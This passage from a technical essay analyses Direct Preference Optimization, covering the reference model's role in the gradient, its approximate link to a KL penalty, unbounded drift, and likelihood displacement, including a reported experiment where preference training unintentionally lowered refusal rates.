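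This argument uses no KL penalty, so a log-ratio in the loss is not enough to show that the loss contains one. In the RLHF derivation, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference. Here, β is the size of the step from the worse policy to the reference, divided by the size of the step from the reference to the target. At β = 0.1, the second step is ten times as long as the first, measured in nats. A small β therefore means a long extrapolation in the direction given by the data.

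Won and colleagues tested the result on small artificial policies, constructing the target and the worse policy to satisfy the assumption exactly. DPO recovered the target, while four alternative losses did not get as close. Because the assumption was built in, the test confirms little beyond the algebra. Won and colleagues also report that the log-ratio explains the preferences in real instruction-following datasets better than the policy's probability alone does. That finding is weaker than the assumption, which requires the two steps to be proportional for every response. This proportionality is not guaranteed when the rejected responses come from a mixture of different models.

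## What the reference model does inside the DPO gradient

The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model on every pair, but that comparison only decides how much each pair contributes to an update. Differentiating the loss on one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

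The bracket sets the direction of a gradient-descent step, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so their gradient is zero and they appear only in the weight, βσ(−βΔ).

### One fixed number per pair

Write $m_\theta$ for the log-odds of a pair under the policy, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The margin is then

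$$\Delta=m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}$$

and $m_{\text{ref}}$ never changes during training. A programmer could compute it once for each pair, store it next to the text, delete the reference model and still get the same training run. Two very different reference models also lead to the same run if they have the same log-odds on the training pairs. One might give the two responses probabilities of $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-42}$, and the other $10^{-90}$ and $10^{-92}$. An explicit KL penalty needs the reference model throughout training, because the reference has to score every new batch of samples.

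The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the opposite label. It starts at one half for every pair, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. It falls towards zero as Δ grows and rises towards one as Δ becomes more negative. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted it as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. In their 2023 experiments, removing the factor could make the language model degenerate. This is evidence that it matters to shrink the weight on a pair as Δ grows. It is weaker evidence that the reference model matters, because removing the factor removes both the shrinking and the reference. A weight of σ(−βm_θ), which doesn't include the reference, would also shrink as m_θ grows.

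Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, call the reference model a "data weight adjuster" and suggest choosing it for that purpose. They train a model once with DPO or a similar method, use the result as the reference, and then train the original model again on the same pairs. Suppose β is 0.1 and the first run raised a pair's log-odds by 20 nats. In the second run, the pair's factor starts at σ(2) = 0.88 and falls to one half only when the policy matches the new reference on that pair. A pair whose log-odds fell by 20 nats in the first run starts at 0.12. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned easily.

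With Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, this improved scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by another language model. The reference in these runs was no longer the model the policy started from, so the gains can't come from holding the policy near its starting point. Pan and colleagues also write that an ordinary reference increasingly penalises deviations as training goes on. The gradient doesn't support this, because a pair with a large margin still pushes the policy further in the same direction, only less strongly.

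### The reference log-odds as a threshold

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a 2024 blog post, makes the role of $m_{\text{ref}}$ easier to see by replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once a condition holds:

$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma\,m_{\text{ref}}-\beta\,m_\theta\big)$$

Standard DPO corresponds to γ = β, and the loss is then zero as soon as $m_\theta\geq m_{\text{ref}}$. The reference log-odds are therefore the minimum log-odds that the policy must give the chosen response over the rejected one. (Cho calls this minimum a margin, as is usual in classification, but it is a different quantity from Δ.) If the reference makes the chosen response 100 times likelier than the rejected one, the policy must make it at least 100 times likelier too. But if the reference makes the rejected response 100 times likelier, the loss is zero even when the policy still favours the rejected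 response by a factor of 99.

The thresholds also depend on how sharp the reference is. Squaring its probabilities and renormalising leaves its ranking of the responses unchanged but doubles every threshold. Cho therefore prefers to tune γ separately from β. With a large γ, most of the learning comes from pairs that the reference already orders correctly, which Cho calls "a weird way to regularize learning".

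Cho adds that DPO with its original loss should learn very little when the policy starts as a copy of the reference. This is true of the hinge version, whose loss starts at zero, but not of the original logistic loss. For every pair, whether or not the reference orders it correctly, the logistic loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and the weight starts at half its maximum. As $m_\theta$ rises past $m_{\text{ref}}$, the weight falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at that threshold, though it falls fastest around $m_\theta=m_{\text{ref}}$.

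### Early fading on pairs that the reference gets wrong

A threshold below zero is a problem if the aim is to make the policy favour the chosen response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, the reference log-odds are −3, and training has raised the policy's log-odds to −1. The margin is now 2, so the factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, but the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

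Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured the log-odds of three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. Even the best version, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Some of these pairs reflect length rather than quality. The probabilities were not adjusted for length, and a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, so the preferred response can have the lower probability simply because it is longer.

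Their remedy, HyPO, replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In a controlled comparison from the same starting model, the policy favoured the chosen response in 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO.

These runs used β = 0.01, so the factor fades much more slowly than in the example. A margin of 2 nats lowers it only from 0.500 to 0.495, and a margin of 200 nats lowers it to 0.12. HyPO also changes the weights from the first step. For a pair with reference log-odds of −50, the factor starts at σ(0.5) = 0.62 under HyPO and at 0.5 under DPO. Some of the improvement may come from this extra initial weight, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of preventing early fading.

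Whether early fading is a fault depends on the goal. On some of these pairs, the KL-regularised optimum leaves the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, so early fading is correct under the RLHF objective, and HyPO gives up that optimum for a better ranking. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the annotator mislabels it, HyPO trains harder on the wrong label than DPO does.

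### How late the weight fades

On most pairs the weight fades late. It has halved from its starting value when σ(−βΔ) = 1/4, which means that $e^{\beta\Delta}=3$, or

$$\Delta=\frac{\ln 3}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, a common setting, this is 10 ln 3, or about 11 nats. By then, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $3^{10}=59{,}049$ relative to the reference.

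| β | Margin at which the weight has halved (nats) | Change in the odds | Margin at which the weight is a tenth of its starting value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 times | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 9 times | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 59,049 times | 29 |
| 0.01 | 110 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times | 294 |

A margin of 11 nats spread over two responses of 300 tokens each is an average shift of 0.018 nats per token, so a policy can reach the point where the weight halves without the probability of any single token changing much. The loss would be the same if the shift were concentrated in a few tokens.

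We can estimate how much the fading weight slows training by assuming that one pair trains alone in very small steps and that the length of the gradient of the margin Δ stays constant. Then βΔ + $e^{\beta\Delta}$ − 1 grows in proportion to training time. At β = 0.1, compared with a weight that stays at its starting value, the first 11 nats of margin take 1.4 times as long, the next 11 take 3.2 times as long, and the 11 after that take 8.7 times as long. The margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

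### A weaker push compared with a pull

The explicit penalty in RLHF has the gradient

$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The pull on an overproduced response grows in proportion to its log-ratio, $\ell_\theta(y)$, like the pull of an elastic tether. Accounts of DPO sometimes use this comparison.

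The difference is clearest for two responses A and B, where A has the higher reward. RLHF pushes the probability of each sampled response up or down according to its reward minus β times its log-ratio, so the push in favour of A over B is the reward gap minus βΔ, where Δ is A's log-ratio minus B's. This push is positive at first, reaches zero when Δ equals the reward gap divided by β, and becomes negative if Δ grows further.

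In DPO the push depends on the labels. If a fraction $p$ of the labels favour A, averaging the gradients for the two labels gives a push of

$$\beta\,\big[p\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]=\beta\,\big[p-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

This example uses β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, so $p$ is 0.73. The next table shows the push under RLHF, under DPO with labels in these proportions, and under DPO with a single label for A. The two DPO columns omit their common factor β, so the signs and trends are comparable but the absolute sizes are not.

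| Δ (nats) | RLHF | DPO, 73% of labels for A | DPO, one label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20 | −1 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 40 | −3 | −0.25 | 0.018 |
| 100 | −9 | −0.27 | 0.00005 |

When the labels are in the right proportions, DPO balances at the same point as RLHF. If the margin is too large, DPO's pull back never exceeds 0.27, the share of labels for B, whereas RLHF's pull keeps growing with the margin. Most preference datasets have only one fixed label per pair, and in that case the DPO gradient shrinks but never reverses. It moves a pair back towards the reference only if Δ has become negative.

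Some relatives of DPO do have a gradient that reverses on a single label. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists the gradients of many such losses. Label-smoothed DPO treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, so its gradient is the one above with $p=1-\varepsilon$. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it changes sign at 22 nats. IPO, which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and co-workers proposed as an alternative to DPO, uses a squared error, and its gradient changes sign at 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at the same β. Both methods pull the margin back to a positive target, so neither returns the policy all the way to the reference.

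In a real run a margin can also fall because of training on other pairs. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the rate of change for a DPO-like loss that includes DPO as a special case. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers infinitely small steps on $N$ pairs, and for DPO its result is

$$\frac{d\Delta_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\;\nabla_\theta\Delta_j\cdot\nabla_\theta\Delta_i$$

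The term with $i=j$ is pair $j$'s own contribution and is never negative, but the other terms can be. If one annotator chose a short answer and another chose a long one, an update that raises the first pair's margin may reduce the second's. When a pair's margin falls, its weight rises again, so the pair contributes more to later updates. This feedback pushes the policy towards the labelled order and has no tendency to bring it closer to the reference.

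### Where a KL penalty does appear

There is nevertheless an exact sense in which the DPO loss contains a KL penalty. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, found it by expanding a family of losses around Δ = 0. For DPO the expansion is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)=\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\Delta^2+\dots$$

The linear term pushes the margin up with constant strength. The squared term is smallest at Δ = 0, where the policy and the reference have the same log-odds, so it pulls the margin back towards zero. It doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. Together, the two terms explain why the weight σ(−βΔ) fades as the margin grows. Near Δ = 0 it is approximately 1/2 − βΔ/4, where 1/2 is the constant push and βΔ/4 is the pull, which grows with the margin.

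To connect the squared term to the KL divergence, suppose that the two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are independent samples from the current policy. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for their log-ratios, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities. With the samples held fixed, the gradient of half the squared margin is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_1-\ell_2)(g_1-g_2)\big]=\mathbb{E}[\ell_1g_1]+\mathbb{E}[\ell_2g_2]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_1g_2]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_2g_1]$$

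The probabilities of all responses always add up to one, so the average of $g$ over the policy's own samples is zero. Since the samples are independent, the last two terms vanish. The first two are equal, and each is the gradient of the reverse KL, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\tfrac12\Delta^2\Big]=2\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

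Tang and colleagues give this identity without the factor of 2 because one line of their derivation has an extra one half, but the direction is right. Before DPO, *VarGrad* (2020), a paper on approximate Bayesian inference, linked the gradient of the variance of a log-ratio to the gradient of the KL divergence. That variance equals the average of half the squared margin over independent pairs.

The squared term therefore contributes β²/2 times the gradient of the reverse KL. Including the linear term makes the connection to RLHF complete. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and both the reward gap and βΔ are small, $p-\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is approximately a quarter of the reward gap minus βΔ. (The first row of the table shows this: 0.23 is close to a quarter of 1.) Averaging over independent pairs from the policy, as before, gives

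$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

Under these conditions, a DPO step is an RLHF step, including the KL penalty, scaled by β/2. So β changes the size of the steps as well as the balance between reward and penalty.

### Large margins and offline data

The approximation fails at large margins because the squared term keeps growing while the true weight levels off at zero. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 5 nats, the exact factor is 0.378 and the approximation is 0.375. At 11 nats, the exact factor is 0.25 and the approximation is 0.225. At 20 nats, the approximation reaches zero, where push and pull would balance, but the exact factor is still 0.12. At 40 nats, the approximation is −0.5, a strong pull back, but the exact factor is 0.018, still a push forward,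 because the higher-order terms of the loss cancel the pull. DPO thus resembles a KL penalty only while the policy is near the reference, where a penalty is least needed.

Offline data cause a separate problem. The proof needs samples from the current policy, both for the cross terms to vanish and for the average of $\ell g$ to equal the gradient of the reverse KL. DPO's data rarely meet this requirement. Even pairs sampled from the starting model match the policy exactly only before the first update, when every margin is zero and there is no pull. While the policy stays close to the starting model, the mismatch is small and the identity remains a fair approximation. If the responses came from other models or from people, the identity may not hold even near the start, because the squared term then measures the change on a different set of responses.

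RLHF has this problem too, since it often reuses samples for several updates. Shah and colleagues note that all the penalties they studied have biased gradients on stale samples, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* makes the same point about the squared log-ratio. But samples get less stale in RLHF, because a run replaces them with new ones from the policy every few updates, while a standard DPO run uses the same responses to the end.

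Tang and colleagues built a small example in which reducing the average squared margin on the data can fail to bring the policy closer to the reference. The reference is a three-humped distribution over numbers, and the policy is the same distribution shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. The data come from three narrow humps in other places. Both the KL divergence and the squared margin are zero when the shift is zero. But the squared margin also has low points at large shifts, so a policy that starts on the far side of a peak in the squared margin can reduce it without reducing the KL divergence. DPO starts from the reference, where the two measures agree, so it avoids this problem at first, though a long run may eventually reach a region where it occurs.

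Tang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence and the squared margin while training summarisation models in 2024, using the squared-error loss of IPO. With a large β, the two rose together. With a small β, the squared margin grew quickly and was a much poorer guide to the KL divergence. In the range where they agreed best, the KL divergence ran from about 0.3 to 32 and half the squared margin from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of about 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying more drastically. For small changes measured on the policy's own samples, half the squared margin should be about twice the KL divergence, but here it was roughly a tenth of it. The squared margin on the fixed pairs seems to have reflected only a small part of the policy's movement.

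In a comparison of several variants of the loss, the KL divergence was slightly less steady with DPO's logistic loss than with most of the others. Later work is consistent with this. In August 2026, Kruzhilov reported DPO runs on Qwen3-4B that had nearly identical loss curves but KL divergences that differed several-fold. The runs used different values of β, and because the loss depends only on the product βΔ, a smaller β with a larger margin Δ can produce the same loss.

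## Where the DPO loss sets no limit on drift

Even with β fixed, two policies can have the same DPO loss but be at very different distances from the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so both log-ratios can fall by the same amount without changing it. When the labels are unanimous, the loss doesn't limit the difference either, because it keeps decreasing as the difference grows, however large β is.

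### Equal loss, unequal drift

Take a prompt with three possible responses and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as before. The data contain a single pair, in which $y_1$ is the chosen response and $y_2$ the rejected one. These two policies have the same DPO loss:

| Policy ($y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$) | Log-ratio of $y_1$ | Log-ratio of $y_2$ | Margin Δ | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Reverse KL (nats) |
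|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.98 | 1.39 | 0.626 | 0.16 |
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | −2.30 | −3.69 | 1.39 | 0.626 | 1.95 |

Both policies make $y_1$ five times as likely as $y_2$, and nothing else about them affects the loss. The first is fairly close to the reference, but the second produces $y_3$, which no annotator has judged, 94% of the time. Every policy of the form $(5t,\,t,\,1-6t)$ has the same loss, and as $t$ approaches zero, the reverse KL approaches 2.30 nats, the maximum for this reference. An explicit KL penalty would distinguish the two policies immediately, because nearly every sample from the second would be $y_3$, with a log-ratio of 2.24.

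Replacing the logistic loss with another function of the margin does not fix this. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a similar example for their own method, IPO, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. When one of three responses is missing from the data, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

Equal loss does not explain why a training run would end at the second policy. Suppose each response had its own logit, the unnormalised score that the softmax function turns into a probability. A gradient step on the pair would raise the logit of $y_1$ by some amount η, lower that of $y_2$ by η and leave $y_3$ alone. The log-probability of $y_1$ would then change by

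$$\eta\,\big(1-\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2)\big)$$

for a small η, and this is never negative. Starting from the reference, such a run reaches a margin of 1.39 at about (0.77, 0.15, 0.08), close to the first policy. But in a language model, with its shared parameters, a step that widens the gap between two responses can also move probability to a third.

### Labels that never disagree

The earlier condition for the lowest average loss, σ(βΔ) = $p$, where $p$ is the share of labels that favour response A over response B, gives a margin of

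$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This margin is finite as long as some labels go each way. The table gives it for two values of β, with the corresponding margin for IPO in the last column:

| Share of labels for A | DPO, β = 1 (nats) | DPO, β = 0.1 (nats) | IPO, β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
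| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5.0 |

Raising β reduces every finite margin in the DPO columns but does not change the last row, where the labels are unanimous. With unanimous labels, the DPO loss approaches its minimum of zero only as the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen response's probability goes to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic, and that β has no effect on the optimum when preferences are fully deterministic.

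Real preferences are rarely certain, but a dataset with one label per pair makes them look certain. Even with three independent labels per pair, if 80% of annotators would choose A, all three labels would agree 52% of the time. Most responses in a large dataset appear only once, so a rejected response usually has no winning comparison to stop its probability from falling.

Similar pairs can partly make up for the missing labels. If annotators disagree about whether short answers are better than long ones, a model that has learned only a general rule about length can't fit all their labels, so its margins stay finite. If the model is large enough to memorise each label separately, only training time limits its margins, which grow more slowly as they get larger because each pair's gradient shrinks.

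To isolate the effect, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three responses, A, B and C. The data had one label for each pair, preferring A to B, B to C, and A to C. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference at larger values of β.

In principle RLHF has the same problem, because a reward model that fits unanimous labels perfectly has to give A an infinitely higher reward than B. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that in practice reward models underfit, partly because practitioners regularise them, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can outweigh them. DPO has no separate reward model whose underfitting could keep the policy close to the reference model.

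IPO's squared error has a finite target even for unanimous labels. In the derivation, each labelled pair counts twice, once in each order. The winner's margin over the loser has a target of 1/β, and the loser's margin over the winner has a target of 0. The two squared errors balance halfway, which gives the loss

$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With two equally likely responses and unanimous labels, the optimal IPO policy gives the preferred one with probability 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. So β still controls the distance from the reference in this case.

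IPO sets the same target for every pair with a single label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is too high when two responses are almost equally good and too low when one is far better. IPO also constrains only the difference between the log-ratios. At β = 0.36, its target is 1.39 nats, so both policies in the first table have an IPO loss of almost zero, including the one that gives $y_3$ 94% of the time.

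### Likelihood displacement

In real training runs, the chosen response often becomes less likely. Several groups reported this in early 2024, including Arka Pal and co-workers, who attributed it to pairs of responses that differ in only a few tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

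Their simplest experiment removed most of the suspected causes. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts. The table gives average results for some of the token pairs:

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
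|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The figures are for the largest drop during training. Conflicts between training examples cannot explain these results, because there was only one example. The effect also appeared in models without the supervised fine-tuning and in models trained with IPO.

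Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and the logit of each token is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may align with the vector of a quite different word.

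A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the token vectors be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never", so that a more negative number means stronger disagreement. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden embedding four steps in this direction changes the three logits by +2, −2 and −3:

| | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
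| Probability after | 0.863 | 0.134 | 0.003 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 1 nat, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, which pushes up the probability of the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

For longer responses, the theory involves the hidden embeddings at every position. It leads to a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected responses,

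$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each subset separately. The chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the subset with the lowest scores. Pal and co-workers had suggested edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a warning sign, but it did not predict these drops.

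### Training a model to refuse

In one experiment, they used DPO to make two chat models better at refusing harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was the preferred one. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

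Training reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% on the training prompts, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Because the models refused most requests before training, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusals in general.

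Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. These pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The models were small, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO generally has this effect. DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests that displacement is often benign in such models. But the experiment is direct evidence that a model can lose a behaviour it already had while DPO training rewards that behaviour.

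### Where the lost probability goes

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland gave a different explanation in 2024, which they called the squeezing effect. A gradient step that pushes down a rejected token lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9.99%, and the rejected token has 0.01%. A step of size 1 changes the first three to about 68%, 25% and 7%. The rejected token had only 0.01% to lose, so nearly all of the most likely token's gain comes from the other two. If the chosen response is one of those two, it loses probability as well.

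*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain the timing. Early in DPO training, the push up on the chosen response dominates, and its probability increases. Later, once the rejected response is very unlikely, each further push down on it squeezes harder, and the chosen response's probability falls along with most others. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Squeezing occurs when the rejected response is already improbable because, although the loss on the pair is small, its weight is still too large to suppress the push.

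Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels the squeezing. This leaves the two-logit update described earlier, in which the chosen token never loses probability. The objection is correct for that model, but once two responses of several tokens diverge, the pushes apply to different contexts and need not cancel. Squeezing may therefore contribute to displacement in real runs even though it can't cause it in the simplest case.

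Later studies agree that displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it extends to test data, and also attributes it to the similarity of chosen and rejected responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four epochs (passes through the data). Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three, with nothing in the loss bringing them back towards the reference.

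In a DPO run reported in *ACPO* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. *ACPO* treats the decline as displacement, but the chosen responses' reward was still positive, so on average they remained more likely than under the reference model.

### Whether the fall matters

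*MaPPO* (2025) credits Rafailov and colleagues with an argument that the log-probability of the chosen responses is expected to fall. If the chosen responses are samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio equals minus the forward KL, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. The assumption is roughly right if the reference model has just had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which is a common first step. But the argument does not support the claim that DPO keeps the policy close to the reference. When it applies, the average fall equals the forward KL, so an average fall of 50 nats means a forward KL of 50 nats.

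Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, reject the assumption. It is more realistic, they say, for both responses in a pair to come from the reference model, with the chosen one being the better of the two. In that case the average over both responses is minus the forward KL, and the average for the chosen responses alone is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta(y_w)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

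on pairs that were not in the training data. For small changes to the policy, the margin grows in proportion to the change and the KL divergence only with its square. If training gives the policy a positive average margin, the chosen responses should therefore gain probability at first. They lose it later only if the forward KL overtakes half the margin. A rise followed by a decline, as in the *ACPO* run, fits this pattern. A fall below the starting point means that the policy has moved a long way for the margin it has gained.

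Song and colleagues also argue that the fall in the chosen responses' probability can be useful. If the data contain only mediocre responses, the best policy must give all of them less probability, including the chosen ones. They tested this on an artificial problem with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, where the reward was a weighted sum of the features. The preference data covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. As DPO learned the weights, the chosen responses became less likely and the best response became more likely. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model had the same effect.

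This depends on the unseen responses sharing features with the seen ones. In a second test, with 500 unrelated responses and data on half of them, Song and colleagues report that DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half. That result must depend on some detail of the set-up. With a separate logit for each response and equal logits at the start, plain gradient descent can only lower the total probability of the unseen half, because every update raises one seen logit by as much as it lowers another. Still, without shared features, the data give no reason to favour one unseen response over another.

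When a task has few correct answers, a fall in the chosen response's probability is less likely to be useful, because most alternatives are wrong and the lost probability will probably go to one of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Razin and colleagues regard those results as earlier cases of catastrophic displacement, although a drop in a benchmark score alone does not show that displacement caused it.

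### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, its negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added NLL term pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a constant weight α. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025; not the Cho who wrote the hinge-loss post) points out that this term can overwhelm the DPO loss. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO's own weight on the chosen response starts at 0.05, one twentieth of the added weight, and shrinks as the margin grows. The NLL term doesn't include the reference model and is minimized only when the chosen response has a probability of 1. It therefore prevents downward drift in that probability but encourages upward drift.

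DPO-Positive, the remedy of Pal and co-workers, does use the reference model. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\ell_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

This breaks the tie in the first table. With β = 0.1 and, for illustration, λ = 5, the first policy's loss stays at 0.626 and the second policy's rises to 1.32. But the rejected response's log-probability can still fall without limit. The policy (0.5, 0.0001, 0.4999) keeps $y_1$ at its reference probability, so there is no penalty, and its margin of 8.3 nats gives it a lower loss than either policy in the table. It also makes $y_3$ five times as likely as under the reference, and its reverse KL is 0.80 nats. The chosen response's log-probability can also fall without raising the loss. At λ = 5, a further 6-nat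 fall in the rejected response's log-probability offsets each nat that the chosen response's falls below its reference value.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With an equal mixture, lowering the policy's probability for the rejected response to zero adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the margin, so any further gain has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response's probability never drops below half its reference value if the loss decreases at every step. The loss does not limit how far that probability can rise, and it reaches its minimum when the policy puts all its probability on the chosen response.

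They compared the four losses by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme test. Under DPO both responses became less likely. The NLL term drove the probability of the chosen response towards 100%, and both of these runs ended far from the reference in KL divergence. DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO stayed close to it, even though neither loss guarantees this. In separate, more ordinary runs, the effect on ability was modest:

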